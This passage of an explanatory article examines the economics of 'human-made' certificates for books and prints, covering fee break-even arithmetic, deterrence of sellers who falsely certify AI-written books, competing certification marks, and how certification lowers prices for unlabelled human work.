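No one seems to have published a study of whether a real human-made certificate changes what people buy or how much they pay. Friedman knew of no study showing that certified books have a higher market value, and noted that publishers didn't seem eager to certify. The Guild calls its mark a competitive advantage and quotes satisfied authors, but gives no sales figures. Zhu repeats a claim that openly human musicians are "gaining ground", also without figures.

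The registers show that authors want certificates, but not that buyers will pay for certified work. Even the evidence of authors' demand is modest, because members get the mark free. When Friedman asked the founder of Verify My Writing why writers pay for its seal, the founder named pride first and standing out in the market second.

Two earlier businesses that offered authors more visibility have struggled. The Authenticity Initiative charges $50 a year for a seal backed by a pledge. In January 2026, Writer Beware found that the Initiative's promised catalogue of pledges still hadn't appeared, and that a rival, Authortegrity, had put its app on hold. Poor management could explain both setbacks just as well as a lack of demand could.

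The closest experiments had mixed results, so they don't show whether a book certificate would increase demand. Conlon and Schwardmann gave some buyers the information about each game that a perfect certificate would provide, and it made no detectable difference to what people paid. The Fair Trade label, however, did increase coffee sales.

The Guild could measure the mark's effect on sales at little cost. It could ask 1,000 authors who are about to certify a book already on sale to wait either a week or three months, chosen at random, before adding the mark to the book's store page. Comparing the two groups' sales over those three months would show the mark's own effect, because the books, prices and authors would be alike on average.

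### What the $10 has to earn

An author on Amazon's 70% royalty keeps about $3.49 from a $4.99 ebook, less a small delivery charge. The author would recover the Guild's fee if the mark led to three extra sales over the life of the book. Recovering the price of a $100 scan and seal from Verify My Writing would take 29 extra sales, and a $200 examination of drafts would take 58. Coral Hart's novels reportedly sold about 250 copies each, so 58 more would be an increase of about 23%, which is a lot to expect from a mark on a novel like hers.

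Raising a book's price after certification is riskier than paying the fee. Suppose an author would sell 250 copies at $4.99, and she raises the price by 8%, to $5.39, once the book carries the mark. If every buyer stays, she earns about $60 more after the fee. If 16 of them leave, she earns less than if she had never certified the book. A similar price rise drove away many buyers of the cheaper Fair Trade coffee, so authors who sell cheap genre fiction would do better to keep the old price and hope for extra sales.

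A dishonest seller also recovers the $10 fee if the mark sells three extra copies of an AI-written book, so a fee low enough for honest beginners won't keep dishonest sellers out. Fear of punishment has to deter them. Suppose a false certificate would bring in 100 extra sales, worth $349. If a seller who is caught actually pays $100,000, a one in 250 chance of being caught is enough to make lying unprofitable on average. If the usual penalty is losing the mark and perhaps $1,000 in sales, the chance has to be above one in three. The Guild doesn't check manuscripts or set aside money for lawsuits, so its scheme is probably closer to the second case for sellers who aren't worried about their reputation.

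### Rival logos and unlabelled books

Shoppers may soon see several similar-looking marks. Besides those already described, Created by Humans has offered authors self-verification since 2024, and VerifiedHuman has separate standards for writers, visual artists, musicians and voice actors. Their definitions of human-made work can differ widely. Authortegrity planned to call a book human-authored if a person had written at least half of it, which would include novels that the Guild would reject.

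If buyers can't tell a strict mark from a lax one, they will place the same moderate trust in both. The lax scheme then benefits from the strict scheme's reputation, and sellers have no reason to pay for the harder test. Certifiers could avoid this by agreeing on a definition, but each has its own fees, members or campaign to consider.

Certificates can also lower the price of human work that doesn't have one. Suppose 1,000 prints are for sale, 750 of them drawn by people, and the buyers from the earlier example would pay $30 for a human print and $14 for an AI one. With no certificates, each print sells for $26. If 500 of the human prints get a certificate that everyone believes, their price rises to $30. The other 500 prints are now half human and half AI, so their price drops to $22. The uncertified human artists lose $4 a print even though their work hasn't changed, and they would now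 gain $8 a print from a certificate instead of $4.

That pressure helps a scheme grow, but it is unfair to anyone who can't join. The novelist Graham Edwards has put the logo on his recent books but can't use it on those published before 2020. In *Proud to be a Human Author*, Edwards (2026) fears that some people will take the missing logo as a sign of AI, even though the models of the time couldn't have written those books. The Society of Authors tells readers not to draw that conclusion. The Society's scheme doesn't yet cover illustrated works or non-members, though Dillon says the Society hopes to include both.

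For now the effect must be tiny. The American and British registers together had about 7,000 titles at the last count, among the millions of books on sale, so a sensible reader can infer almost nothing from a missing logo. Its absence would begin to matter if a large publisher certified its whole list, or if a shop let customers hide uncertified books.

### What a higher price would require

How much a certificate can add to the price depends on the premium buyers would pay for work they were sure was human-made, and on how much surer the certificate makes them. For the prints, that premium is $16. If buyers believe that 95% of certified prints and 75% of unlabelled ones are human-made, the certificate adds 20% of $16, or $3.20. If lax checks lower the figure for certified prints to 80%, the certificate adds only 80 cents.

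To raise the second number, a scheme needs one definition that shoppers can understand and a real chance that a false claim will cost more than it earns. Checking every book thoroughly would be too expensive for most authors. A cheaper scheme would have every author sign a promise and keep drafts, and would check a random few per cent of titles, plus any that a detector flags. At $200 a check, examining one title in 20 would add $10 to the average fee. Shoppers also have to see the mark before paying, so it needs to be on the store page or front cover, not just the copyright page.

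A certificate can add no more to a work's price than the premium buyers would pay if they were sure a human made it. If they would pay only 50 cents extra for a stranger's print they knew to be human-made, even a perfect certificate could add at most 50 cents. The experiments with real money suggest that this premium is small for strangers' work, but it may be larger when buyers know something about the maker. For example, a painter who films herself at work gives buyers a reason to care that she made the picture, as well as evidence that she did.
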